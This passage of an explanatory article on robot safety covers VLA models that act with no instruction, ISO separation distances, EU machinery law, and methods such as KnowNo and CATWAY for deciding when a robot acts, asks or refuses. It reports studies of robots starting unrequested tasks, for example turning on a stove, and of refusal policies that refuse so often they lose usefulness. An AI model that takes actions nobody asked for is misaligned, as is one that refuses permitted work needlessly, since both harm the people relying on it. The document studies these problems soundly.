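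That advantage disappeared on harder tasks. When the robot had to visit four checkpoints in order without entering any cell twice, the reasoning model's success rate fell to 22.0%. Commands with explicit waypoints succeeded about 35% of the time, and those that stated only the goal succeeded about 15% of the time. Refusals rose to 15.9%, so the model became more cautious as it failed more often.

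Dicke concludes that the reasoning model tended to refuse rather than produce an unsafe plan. The first task doesn't support this, because the model produced a route with a collision about six times as often as it refused. The two models also differ in more than reasoning, and both are old by late-2026 standards. The prompt contained the map and the safety rules, so the models had to apply stated rules to vague commands. For the drilling command, a model would also have to infer that the clamp matters.

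Phrases such as "I made a mistake" in the reasoning text were a useful warning sign. On the hardest task, 94.6% of attempts succeeded when the text contained no such phrases, but only 7.1% did when it contained three. A robot could pause for a check when several appear, although Dicke cautions that longer texts also have more room for them.

### Robots that start without an instruction

The most basic unstated condition of any command is that somebody has asked for something. A person who hears nothing, or only a stray remark from the next bench, doesn't pick up a drill. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, published in October 2026, Jang, Choi and colleagues tested whether VLAs also remain idle when nobody has asked them to act.

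They used a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm can perform ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. They tested six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) from five model families, and ran each from the same 200 starting states. They changed only the instruction between conditions, keeping the same objects and random seeds, so any difference in behaviour came from the words. A robot counted as holding still if it completed no task, touched nothing and kept its arm within 5 cm of where it began.

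None of the six checkpoints kept the robot still in any of the 200 runs with an empty instruction. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the requested task, then the percentage in which it completed any task when the instruction named none.

| Checkpoint | Normal instruction | Empty instruction | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 86.5 |
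| GR00T N1.7, tuned by the researchers | 92.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, official version | 96.0 | 43.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

SmolVLA rarely completed a task, but it moved every time. With an empty instruction, it touched the stove in 198 of 200 runs. Each of the other models tended to do the same one or two tasks. π0.5 usually put the bowl on the plate. The researchers' tuned version of GR00T turned on the stove in 45 of its 200 runs without being asked to do anything.

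Ordinary tests miss this behaviour because they check only whether the robot completed the task assigned to each starting state. Given an empty instruction, the same version of GR00T completed one of the ten tasks in 63.0% of runs, but it completed the assigned task in only 6.5%.

The instruction determined which task the robots did, but had no influence on whether they started. When Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T checkpoints the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the robots completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of runs.

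This was clearest when the researchers gave the two GR00T checkpoints impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red". Neither checkpoint held still in any of its 200 runs. One completed some other task in 61.0% of its runs, and the other did so in 73.0%. The checkpoint the researchers tuned also completed some task in 63.5% of runs when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

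### Why the models never learned to hold still

Jang and colleagues trace the problem to how engineers train these models. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and the model learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Some engineers also delete the moments when the robot isn't moving. The training data therefore contain no examples where the correct response is to do nothing, so the model produces a movement for every input.

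The same cause could affect preconditions. A person recording drilling demonstrations will clamp the panel and clear the bench before starting the recording. The training data would then contain hundreds of safe setups but no example of a robot declining to drill a loose panel. Unless engineers deliberately add such examples, demonstrations are likely to leave out much of the same information as spoken commands.

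The researchers tried to correct the behaviour in three ways. The simplest was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before every instruction. It didn't make any checkpoint hold still on an empty or meaningless instruction. Three checkpoints completed more unrequested tasks, and SmolVLA's success on normal instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The models apparently treated the sentence as part of the task description. A prompt that allowed abstention worked much better on one of Yeke and colleagues' planners, but planners can write a refusal, while these VLAs produce only movements. The researchers tested only one wording, so another might do better.

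They also built a gate that compares two predictions before the robot moves. The VLA predicts its first movements under the real instruction and again under an empty one, using the same camera image and random seed. The robot may start only if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold, which the researchers set from how much predictions vary when only the random noise changes. For their GR00T checkpoint, the threshold was 1.179. The typical difference was well above that for a normal instruction (2.670) and well below it for "do something" (0.227) and "xxx" (0.175).

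For five checkpoints, the gate held the arm still in at least 96% of runs without a real task and wrongly blocked at most 5% of normal instructions. With π0.5, it blocked 22.0% of normal instructions and let through 34.0% of the "xxx" runs. Some of the blocked instructions asked for the task that π0.5 tends to do anyway, so the words made little difference to its first movements.

Even a perfect gate would measure only whether the words changed the robot's movements. It would pass "Drill a hole at the centre of the panel" even if a colleague's hand were on the panel. The gate also decides only once, at the start. It couldn't monitor a job in progress, because by the 75th of 300 steps, most movements that GR00T produced for different instructions were too similar for the gate to distinguish.

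Finally, the researchers retrained GR00T with the missing examples. They replaced 15% of the instructions with empty, neutral or random text and made holding still the correct response. They trained three models this way, each with a different random seed. In 1,800 runs with empty or meaningless instructions, the retrained models completed no tasks and almost never touched anything. But in many runs, two of the three let the arm drift more than 5 cm because small movements added up, which would be unacceptable with a drill bit near somebody's hand. One of them held still in as few as 1.0% of runs, depending on the input.

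Retraining also did not help with instructions that sounded reasonable but named an absent object. The retrained models never held still on these and completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs, about as often as the version trained without the extra examples. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like an instruction, but not to check whether an instruction was possible in the scene.

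An engineer could instead cut power to the arm whenever there is no command. This would handle the empty instruction but not "do something" or "xxx", which led five of the six checkpoints to perform unrequested tasks about as often as the empty instruction did. A workshop microphone also picks up plenty of speech that isn't meant for the robot, so the robot would need some other way to establish that the words it hears are a command and that the speaker is allowed to give it.

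### Larger models and a supervisor above the VLA

Supporters of the common-sense view can fairly object that these results come from small, open models tuned for one simulated kitchen. Jang and colleagues did not use a real robot, include a hazardous task or measure harm. The result for impossible actions comes from two checkpoints with the same architecture. The study included none of the large proprietary VLAs, and models with broader training might have learned when to wait.

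But the explanation would also apply to a larger model, which would still have no examples of holding still if it learned only from completed tasks. Sellers of large VLAs for use near people could run the same test, and buyers should ask for the results.

A stronger reply is that the VLA doesn't have to judge requests, because a reasoning model can handle them first and send the VLA only suitable commands. Gemini Robotics 2 works this way. The reasoning model could identify "paint the cabinet red" as impossible for this robot and "see you later" as a remark to somebody else. It can also refuse in words, which the VLAs in the study couldn't do.

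This makes the robot only as safe as the commands it receives from the upper model, and the available tests suggest that such models still send too many bad ones. Even the best planner in Yeke and colleagues' test failed to abstain on most of the faulty instructions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test called PRISM in which working out what people had left unsaid was "a significant bottleneck for all model families".

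More recently, *LEASH* (November 2026) tested six models in charge of robots that plan and act for themselves, and found harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92%. The choice of model evidently makes a large difference, but even the lowest rate is about one in eleven. *LEASH* therefore adds a separate safety layer, in which the planner and three checkpoints on its actions all follow the same safety policy.

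A reasoning model could still be very useful in such a layer, because it may identify hazards the engineer forgot. Before the robot drills, the model could add checks for the clamp, eye protection or a pipe behind the panel. It should not be able to remove a check an engineer wrote, such as the one for people within reach.

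## How to represent the people a task needs or endangers

When an engineer writes a check for people, the simplest record the robot can keep is a single fact, "human present". Suppose that, for the command "Drill a hole at the centre of the panel", a training workshop requires a supervisor to be in the room and nobody to be within reach of the bit.

| Who is in the room | Human present | May the robot drill? |
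|---|---|---|
| Nobody | false | no |
| The supervisor, standing well back | true | yes |
| The supervisor, with a hand on the panel | true | no |
| A visitor, standing well back | true | no |

The flag is true in the last three rows, but the robot may drill in only one of them. Requiring the flag to be true would let the robot drill with the supervisor's hand on the panel, while requiring it to be false would let the robot drill only when nobody is supervising. exePlan's human-requirements field avoided this problem only because it held no conditions about who was present.

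### One predicate for each kind of requirement

A predicate is a statement with blanks, such as "p is within reach of the bit", that becomes true or false once specific people or objects fill them. The drilling job needs a separate predicate, with its own evidence, for each kind of human requirement.

| Kind | Condition | Evidence that could establish it | How long the evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
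| Exclusion | For every person p, p is not within reach of the bit | A scanner, light curtain or pressure mat that covers every approach | A fraction of a second while the bit turns |
| Attendance | For some person p, p is a supervisor and is watching the bench | An identity check, plus a spoken "I'm watching" or a switch that the supervisor holds down | Until the supervisor releases the switch, or a few seconds after a camera last saw them |
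| Authority | The speaker may order drilling | A badge or login that matches a list of permitted jobs | One order |
| Manner | The drill stays within the agreed speed and force | The drill's own sensors (the word "slowly" only sets the limit) | One sensor reading |

A robot can establish attendance by seeing the supervisor once. Exclusion applies to everybody, so the robot can establish it only if its sensors cover every place from which a person could reach the bit.

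Detection errors also have opposite effects on the two conditions. A camera that misses a person may report a clear area when somebody is at the bench, which is dangerous, but if it misses the supervisor, the job is only delayed. A camera that mistakes a coat on a chair for a person stops the drill needlessly, but the same mistake could make the coat count as the supervisor. The sensor that checks whether the area is clear should therefore err towards reporting people, and the check for the supervisor should require a positive identification.

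The lifetimes in the table are judgments about how quickly each fact can change. As with "known-clear", each fact becomes unknown when its lifetime runs out. For exclusion, an engineer can calculate the maximum lifetime. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses standard approach speeds of 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand. If a camera finds nobody within 4 metres of the bench, someone just outside that distance could walk to it in 2.5 seconds. If a hole takes ten seconds to drill, this evidence would expire a quarter of the way through.

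Authority changes more slowly, but it should still cover only the job the person ordered. Otherwise, a visitor could say "and another one next to it" after a machinist ordered a hole, and the robot would drill the second hole on the machinist's authority. Authority also should not override the other conditions. Even if a supervisor is entitled to order any hole in the workshop, the robot should not drill while somebody's fingers are on the panel.

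### Taking exclusion out of the planner

Because evidence about exclusion goes out of date quickly, many safety engineers would keep that condition out of the language planner. They would assign it to a separately certified safety function, a part of the control system whose only job is to prevent injury.

There is a strong case for protecting bystanders with a function that never processes language, because the words of a command don't determine who is within reach. "Drill a hole", "put a screw in here" and a misheard command all require the same empty space around a turning bit. Such a function can't misinterpret an order, and it keeps working when the planner crashes, relies on a guess or follows an order from somebody who shouldn't have given one.

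Engineers can also estimate how often such a function will fail, and a certifier needs that estimate. Ding and colleagues at Siemens cite a reference design for an emergency stop. The part that detects the stop signal has an estimated 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, and the part that evaluates it has 5.00 × 10⁻⁹. Together, that is about one dangerous failure in 170 million hours.

Protection that depends on people following a rule can fail. In July 1984, a robot in an automated die-casting system at an American factory fatally pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel pole. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the US government's research agency for workplace safety, investigated and reported that the man had entered the robot's working range while it was running, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor. He had 15 years of experience in die casting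 and had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

A "human present" flag and a check for a trained operator would both have been true, and only the exclusion condition failed. The institute recommended barriers with gates that stop the robot when somebody opens them, and backup sensors that stop it when a person crosses the barrier. The back end of the robot struck the man, so a planner's precondition such as "no person near the workpiece" might have held when the robot moved.

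### The protective stop and the separation distance

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Part 2, which covers complete robot installations, puts the separation distance in a normative annex (ISO, 2025), so anyone claiming to meet the standard has to follow it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that part 1 now defines 81 terms, up from 38. The new terms include "monitored standstill", in which the robot stays powered while a safety function checks that it doesn't move.

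A protective stop halts the robot automatically when a safety device detects a person, whereas somebody has to press an emergency stop. In Ding and colleagues' test cell, for example, a light curtain guards the open side. If anybody interrupts its beams, the robot stops and can't restart until the person has left and an operator has acknowledged the stop at a control panel.

Speed and separation monitoring allows the robot to keep working while people are about, provided that they are far enough away for it to stop before they reach it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066 for the smallest permitted distance:

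S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table shows an example for a small robot arm. All the inputs except the person's speed come from *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026). The arm moves at 0.3 metres per second, takes 0.08 seconds to react and then needs 0.15 seconds to stop. The person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, and the calculation assumes that the arm slows at a constant rate when braking.

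| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.37 |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.02 |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.3 × 0.15 ÷ 2 | 0.02 |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | given | 0.08 |
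| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | given | 0.02 |
| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | given | 0.02 |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | sum | 0.53 |

More than two-thirds of the distance comes from the person's movement, so it depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. Because the workspace was small, the original study assumed 0.8 metres per second, which gives a distance of only 0.35 metres. Someone walking in at a normal pace could then reach the arm before it stopped.

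The bit also has to stop. If it takes two seconds to spin down after the power goes off, the person can cover 3.33 metres in the meantime. S_p then rises to about 3.5 metres, and the supervisor would have to watch from across the room. A brake on the spindle would shorten the distance far more than a quicker arm would.

The same formula shows why a language planner is a poor substitute for the safety function. If the robot took 0.96 seconds to react, which is the average timing error Hansen and Xu measured, S_p in the first case would be 2.2 metres instead of 0.53. Even 2.2 metres would be too short, because a safe distance has to allow for the slowest reaction, not the average.

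### How the distance works in practice

Many installations use two zones. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors a protective field close to the robot and a warning field around it. If the protective field ends at distance d₀ and the warning field at d₁, the robot's speed for a person at distance d between them is

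v = v_nominal × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

If the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1.5 metres, the robot slows to half speed when a person is 1 metre away. It stops when the person is at 0.5 metres and returns to full speed once the warning field is empty. A scanner mounted at ankle height detects legs but not an outstretched arm, so it needs a much larger value for C than the 8 centimetres in the example.

Stopping a robot to protect people slows production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a stop zone made of spheres around the arm's links that grow as the arm speeds up and shrink as it slows. The program recalculates the spheres every tenth of a second. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety stops, but was still faster than when the robot simply slowed according to its distance from people.

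Pressure to recover that time can lead engineers to make the distance depend on recognising people. Himmelsbach and colleagues wanted robots to stop slowing down for passing delivery vehicles, so they proposed using a thermal camera to distinguish people from machines and setting S_h to zero when a machine approaches. They point out that mistaking a warm vehicle for a person would only waste time.

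The opposite mistake, classing a person as a vehicle, is the dangerous one because it removes the largest term from the formula. A robot that relied on the wider-angle of the two cameras could make this mistake with an approaching person, since anyone more than 2 metres away looked no warmer than an empty room. The narrower-angle camera distinguished people at up to 4 metres, but it covers much less of the room.

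The safety function may contain a neural network. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that uses deep learning to locate people and sets the robot's speed accordingly. The system still doesn't depend on how commands are worded, but using a neural network weakens the case for a separate safety layer, because a trained network's failure rate is much harder to calculate than a light curtain's.

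### What a distance cannot tell the robot

Critics of a purely distance-based approach argue that it treats all people and objects alike. The care-home robot imagined by Rachman and colleagues can't hand coffee to a frail resident from half a metre away. ISO/TS 15066 also allows power and force limiting, where the robot may touch people if the contact is too gentle to injure them. But limiting force doesn't make contact with scalding coffee or a turning drill bit safe.

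Neither method can determine whether the person is a child or whether a carer should be there. A separation monitor reacts when somebody arrives, and a scanner rates an empty room as the safest state, but an attendance condition fails when somebody leaves.

ISO's limits on its standard support this criticism. ISO (2025) says it wrote ISO 10218 for industrial environments that exclude the public and admit only working adults. The scope of part 2 excludes places open to the public or to non-working adults, as well as certain dangerous loads such as molten metals and acids (ISO, 2025). The distances therefore rest on some assumptions about people and loads that a home robot would have to check for itself.

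Even in a factory, the safety function depends partly on the command. ISO holds that only a particular application, including its tool, workpiece and program, can be certified as collaborative, not a robot in general. A robot that takes spoken orders may change all of these from one order to the next. If somebody tells it to swap its gripper for a drill that takes two seconds to spin down, a protective field of 0.53 metres becomes about 3 metres too small.

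So the planner needs conditions on people as well. For the coffee, it could require that the drink is below a set temperature or that the recipient is an adult who can hold the cup safely. If the robot can't confirm either, the planner could require a carer to be present. For the drill, it could require that somebody has approved the protective field for the tool now in the robot's hand.

These conditions are safest if they can only add restrictions. The planner could request a lower speed or a wider field when it recognises a child, but it should not be able to shrink the field, even if it classifies everyone present as an expert. A recognition error would then delay the task or, at worst, leave people with the protection they already had.

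### When somebody walks in after the robot has approved the plan

Suppose the workshop uses a drill with a brake, a protective field of 0.53 metres and a warning field that ends at 1.5 metres. The planner checks its conditions before each action, and drilling is a single action that takes ten seconds.

| Event | Planner | Separation monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The machinist orders the hole while the supervisor watches from 3 metres away | Confirms the order, the supervisor, the clamp and the clear area, and approves the plan | Finds the fields empty and permits movement |
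| Three seconds into the drilling, a visitor walks up to the bench | Misses the visitor, because its next check is seven seconds away | Slows the arm at 1.5 metres and stops the arm and the bit at 0.53 |
| The visitor knocks the clamp loose and steps back | Must check the clamp again | Finds the fields empty and permits movement |
| The supervisor escorts the visitor out | Finds that nobody is attending and holds the job | Permits movement |
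| The visitor calls "Carry on!" from the doorway | Rejects the order because the speaker has no authority | Permits movement |

The visitor takes about 0.6 seconds to walk from the edge of the warning field to the edge of the protective field. SafeGate's run-time monitor would miss the visitor for the same reason as this planner. In the last three rows, however, the separation monitor would let the robot drill a loose panel with no supervisor, on a stranger's orders.

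The loose clamp is the easiest of these problems to overlook because the planner recorded the clamp as closed before the visitor arrived, and nothing the robot did has changed that record. After a protective stop, the robot should therefore discard every stored fact that a person at the bench could have changed, including the panel's position. If the workshop requires somebody to acknowledge the stop, as Ding and colleagues do, the system should also check that this person has the authority to do so, since the visitor could otherwise press the button.

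### Standards for home robots and humanoids

The standards for robots outside ordinary factory cells are less advanced. The table gives their status as ISO listed it in June 2026.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and installations | Published in February 2025 | Homes and places open to the public |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Final draft awaiting approval, to replace the 2014 edition | Industrial and medical robots |
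| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively, including humanoids | Committee draft under review | Homes, and loads such as molten metals and acids |

The new version of ISO 13482 would apply to the care-home robot. ISO says the new version considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. But the proposed update sets no limits and provides no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), where the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that this is a serious gap. A manufacturer could follow the standard's risk assessment process and still have to decide alone how hot a cup the robot may hand to a ninety-year-old.

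According to ISO's proposal for the humanoid standard, no existing standard covered balancing robots in industry. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO leaves integrating these robots into applications to a later part. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

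A separate safety function also suits humanoids poorly, because it normally protects people by cutting the power. An industrial arm without power comes to rest, but a walking humanoid falls over, possibly onto the person the safety function was meant to protect. To stop safely, the humanoid has to stay balanced, which requires its ordinary control software to keep working.

Ding and colleagues examined how much of a safety function could still be certified despite this problem. They put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3-by-1.5-metre cell with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller. Established methods could assess everything up to the stop signal leaving the controller, but not the robot's response, because nobody has a failure rate for its balancing software. For a humanoid with a drill, an engineer could still use a separate certified switch to cut power to the bit while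 the legs stay powered, which would protect people from the drill but not from a falling robot.

### What EU law requires from January 2027

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The Northern Ireland Assembly confirms this date, although the text adopted in 2023 and published on EUR-Lex gave 14 January. The Regulation treats the kinds of human requirement separately, much as the predicates above do, and has no general rule about "human presence".

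To keep people away from moving parts, the law requires protective devices that prevent the parts from starting while the operator can reach them. People must also be unable to reach the parts while they move. If a component of the device is missing or fails, the machine must stop or not start. So if a robot can't tell whether anyone is there because a sensor is broken, the law doesn't let it assume that nobody is. Autonomous mobile machines must work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed.

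On attendance, CEN-CENELEC's *Main changes between Annex I of machinery directive 2006/42/CE and Annex III* (2023) lists a "supervisory function" for autonomous mobile machines among the Regulation's additions to the old Directive. A machine that needs this function must be unable to operate when the function is inactive. But the supervisor may be remote and need not watch all the time, so a workshop that wants a supervisor in the room must add that condition itself.

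On authority, the Regulation requires manufacturers of mobile machines to prevent unauthorised use of the controls where necessary. A machine with several operating modes may also restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator. The Regulation contains less about manner, but it forbids uncontrolled changes to a machine's parameters where these could be dangerous.

These rules are hard to apply to spoken commands. A machine may start only when somebody deliberately operates a control device provided for the purpose, and such devices must be clearly visible and work without ambiguity. As an exception, a machine in automatic mode may start without anyone's intervention if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer could try to rely on that exception for speech, but would have to show that a misheard sentence can't endanger anyone.

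The Regulation also limits what a planner may change. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules in ways that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer of a robot that accepts open-ended orders will have to define that task in advance, and a definition as broad as "whatever the user asks for" is unlikely to satisfy an inspector.

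An outside body must assess any safety function that uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an EU law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment, which requires the European Commission to adopt the detailed requirements in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

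### Evidence that would settle the division of work

The most useful experiment would run the same jobs with the safety function alone, with the planner's conditions alone, and with both. It should measure how long people are exposed to a hazard, since a completed task can still endanger somebody. The trials should include people who walk in during an action, supervisors who leave, and hot or sharp loads.

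If the planner's exclusion check did not prevent any exposures that the safety function missed, engineers could leave exclusion to the safety function and use the planner's check only to avoid starting tasks pointlessly. If most of the remaining exposures involved hot cups, children or absent carers, conditions on people would deserve much more of the development effort, at least for homes. The results may well differ between a workshop and a care home.

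Engineers would also need to know how many times per hour of operation a robot mistakes a child for an adult or a visitor for a supervisor, so that they could compare that rate with the failure rate of a light curtain. Needless stops matter too, because workers may look for ways around a scanner that cuts their output by a tenth. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* offers a way to study this by tracking where people stand over time and comparing the existing safety zones with a proposed alternative.

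Records required by the Machinery Regulation will soon provide some of the evidence. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These records serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies with the law, so researchers will need the manufacturers' cooperation to study them.

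## Whether the robot should infer a missing value, ask or refuse

A separation monitor can stop the drill when somebody comes too close, but it can't supply the rest of what "Drill a hole at the centre of the panel" leaves out. Suppose the planner has found that it doesn't know how wide the hole should be, how fast to drill, or whether the panel is clamped. For each gap, the robot can infer a value, ask somebody or refuse the job. Researchers disagree about which should be the normal response.

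The argument for inferring a missing value is that people leave out what they expect the listener to work out, and that asking about every detail may take longer than doing the job by hand. Methods that use common sense to fill in a verb's missing roles rely on this idea. But no one can tell a wrong guess from a right one until the robot acts on it, for example by starting to drill.

Asking replaces the guess with information from somebody who may actually have it, at the price of that person's attention. *PACT* (2026) builds this burden into a score called Clarification Utility:

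U = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

A robot that never asks and is right 90% of the time scores 0.9, while one that asks at every step and is always right scores only 0.5. This penalty for asking may be sensible for a robot that hands over parts, but it would be bad for one that uses a drill, because the score counts picking the wrong screw and cutting someone's hand as one error each.

Refusing prevents the immediate danger, but a robot that refuses too often is of little use. *When Robots Say No* (2025) measured this trade-off in a simulation that represents commands as numbers rather than language. A robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70.2%. A simple rule that refused risky commands cut this to 25.8%, with 10.6 refusals per episode. A policy trained by trial and error cut it to 0.5%, but refused 19.2 times per episode. People may not put up with so many refusals for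 long. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses.

### Which gaps have a safe default

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all missing values alike. In the rules for writing test commands, Derner counts a command as ambiguous if it has "a missing parameter without a safe default", which implies that the robot needn't ask when a safe default exists. A default is safe if a wrong choice does no harm and somebody can easily correct it.

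| Gap in the drilling command | Safe default | What to do if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | a low speed | |
| Width of the hole | a narrow pilot hole, which somebody can widen later | |
| Which of two panels | none | ask the person who gave the order |
| Whether the panel is clamped | none | read a switch, fit a clamp or ask someone at the bench |
| Whether anyone is within reach | none | rely on the safety sensors |
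| Whether the speaker may order the job | none | check a badge or login |

Drilling too slowly wastes a few minutes, but no assumption about the clamp lets the robot start safely. Assuming that the panel is clamped could be dangerous, and if the robot assumes that it is loose, it has to fit a clamp first.

Whether a default is acceptable also depends on the job. A pilot hole is harmless in a panel that needs a hole anyway, but it ruins a panel that must stay watertight. An engineer would therefore have to approve defaults for each kind of task, much as Liu and Zhang's crowd supplied recommended values. The engineer would also have to check what happens when a value is wrong.

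The last column of the table also matters because the person who gave the order is often the wrong person to ask. Yeke and colleagues give examples of missing information that a camera can't provide, such as how hot the cups on a table are and which snack is the user's favourite. Only the user knows the favourite snack, but anyone with a thermometer can check the cups. If a visitor orders drilling and the robot doesn't know whether visitors may do so, it should ask someone other than the visitor.

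### KnowNo: ask when more than one action remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the best-known method for deciding when a robot should ask. KnowNo uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to turn a language model's unreliable confidence into a rule with a known error rate.

For each step, the language model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score.

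To set the program's cut-off, an engineer next collects several hundred example scenarios, 400 in the published tests, and labels the correct action in each. For each example, the program calculates 1 minus the score of the correct action, so a high number means that the model had little confidence in that action. To keep the correct action in 85% of new scenarios, the program sorts the 400 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 341st as q. In a new scenario, it keeps every option whose score is at least 1 − q. (In practice, Ren and colleagues set the cut-off slightly more strictly, to allow for an unlucky set of examples.) If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

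Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and two panels lie on the bench. If "drill the left panel" scores 0.5 and "drill the right panel" scores 0.4, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which panel to drill. If they score 0.9 and 0.05, only the first is above it, so the robot drills the left panel.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food, aiming for a 75% success rate. KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when the robot always took its best guess, but it asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. A simpler rule with about the same success rate asked in 72% of steps and in every trial.

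The guarantee holds even when the model is poor. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the options labelled D and E, KnowNo still reached its target by asking more often. But the guarantee requires that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples, that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers faithfully.

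A robot calibrated in a kitchen therefore has no guarantee in a workshop. Recalibrating it may not take long, since labelling the examples took an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. In the drilling example, the description of the objects is a bigger problem. If the text doesn't mention the clamp, the model could score "drill at the centre" at 0.95, and the robot would start drilling without asking.

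The guarantee is also an average across scenarios. A robot that is allowed to fail in 15% of scenarios could meet its target and still fail in every scenario with a loose panel, if these were rare enough. For a drill, an engineer would want a separate error rate for the dangerous cases.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Its program samples several movements from the robot's trained policy, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then compares these descriptions with the instruction to narrow down the options, which include "none of the above". If one outcome remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and learns from the correction. This separates what the user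 wants from whether the robot can do it, which KnowNo treats as a single question.

CLARA, also from 2023, added the option to refuse. When the model's answers to a command vary by more than a set cut-off, the program asks the model whether the robot could do the task at all. If the answer is no, the program refuses and explains why. Otherwise, it asks the user a question. Park and colleagues set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of the variation for clear commands, so about one clear command in five exceeds it. With the best of three models, now long out of date, CLARA classified 71% of commands correctly.

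### CATWAY: a price for every mistake

KnowNo and CLARA set their cut-offs without considering what a mistake would cost. Derner, in work from November 2026, starts from the costs instead. CATWAY chooses among three actions, depending on which of its four conditions a command is likely to be in. An operator fills in a table, called a loss matrix, that gives the cost of each action under each condition. Derner used these values:

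| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is 1 for asking an unnecessary question, 4 for refusing an acceptable order, and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one. Asking about an unsafe order has a penalty of 2 because the person may insist and the robot may give in.

Because the condition that applies is uncertain, the program estimates a probability for each one. For each action, it multiplies these probabilities by the penalties in the table and adds the results. It then picks the action with the lowest total. The next table shows this calculation for three commands that are certain to be unambiguous and feasible.

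| Estimate | Execute | Ask | Refuse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% clear, 10% unsafe | 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 | 1 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.10 = 1.1 | 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 | ask |
| 96% clear, 4% unsafe | 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.96 + 2 × 0.04 = 1.04 | 4 × 0.96 = 3.84 | execute |
| 35% clear, 65% unsafe | 20 × 0.65 = 13.0 | 1 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.65 = 1.65 | 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 | refuse |

For such commands, the robot executes only if the probability of "clear" is above 18/19 (about 94.7%) and refuses only if the probability of "unsafe" is above 60%. It asks in all other cases.

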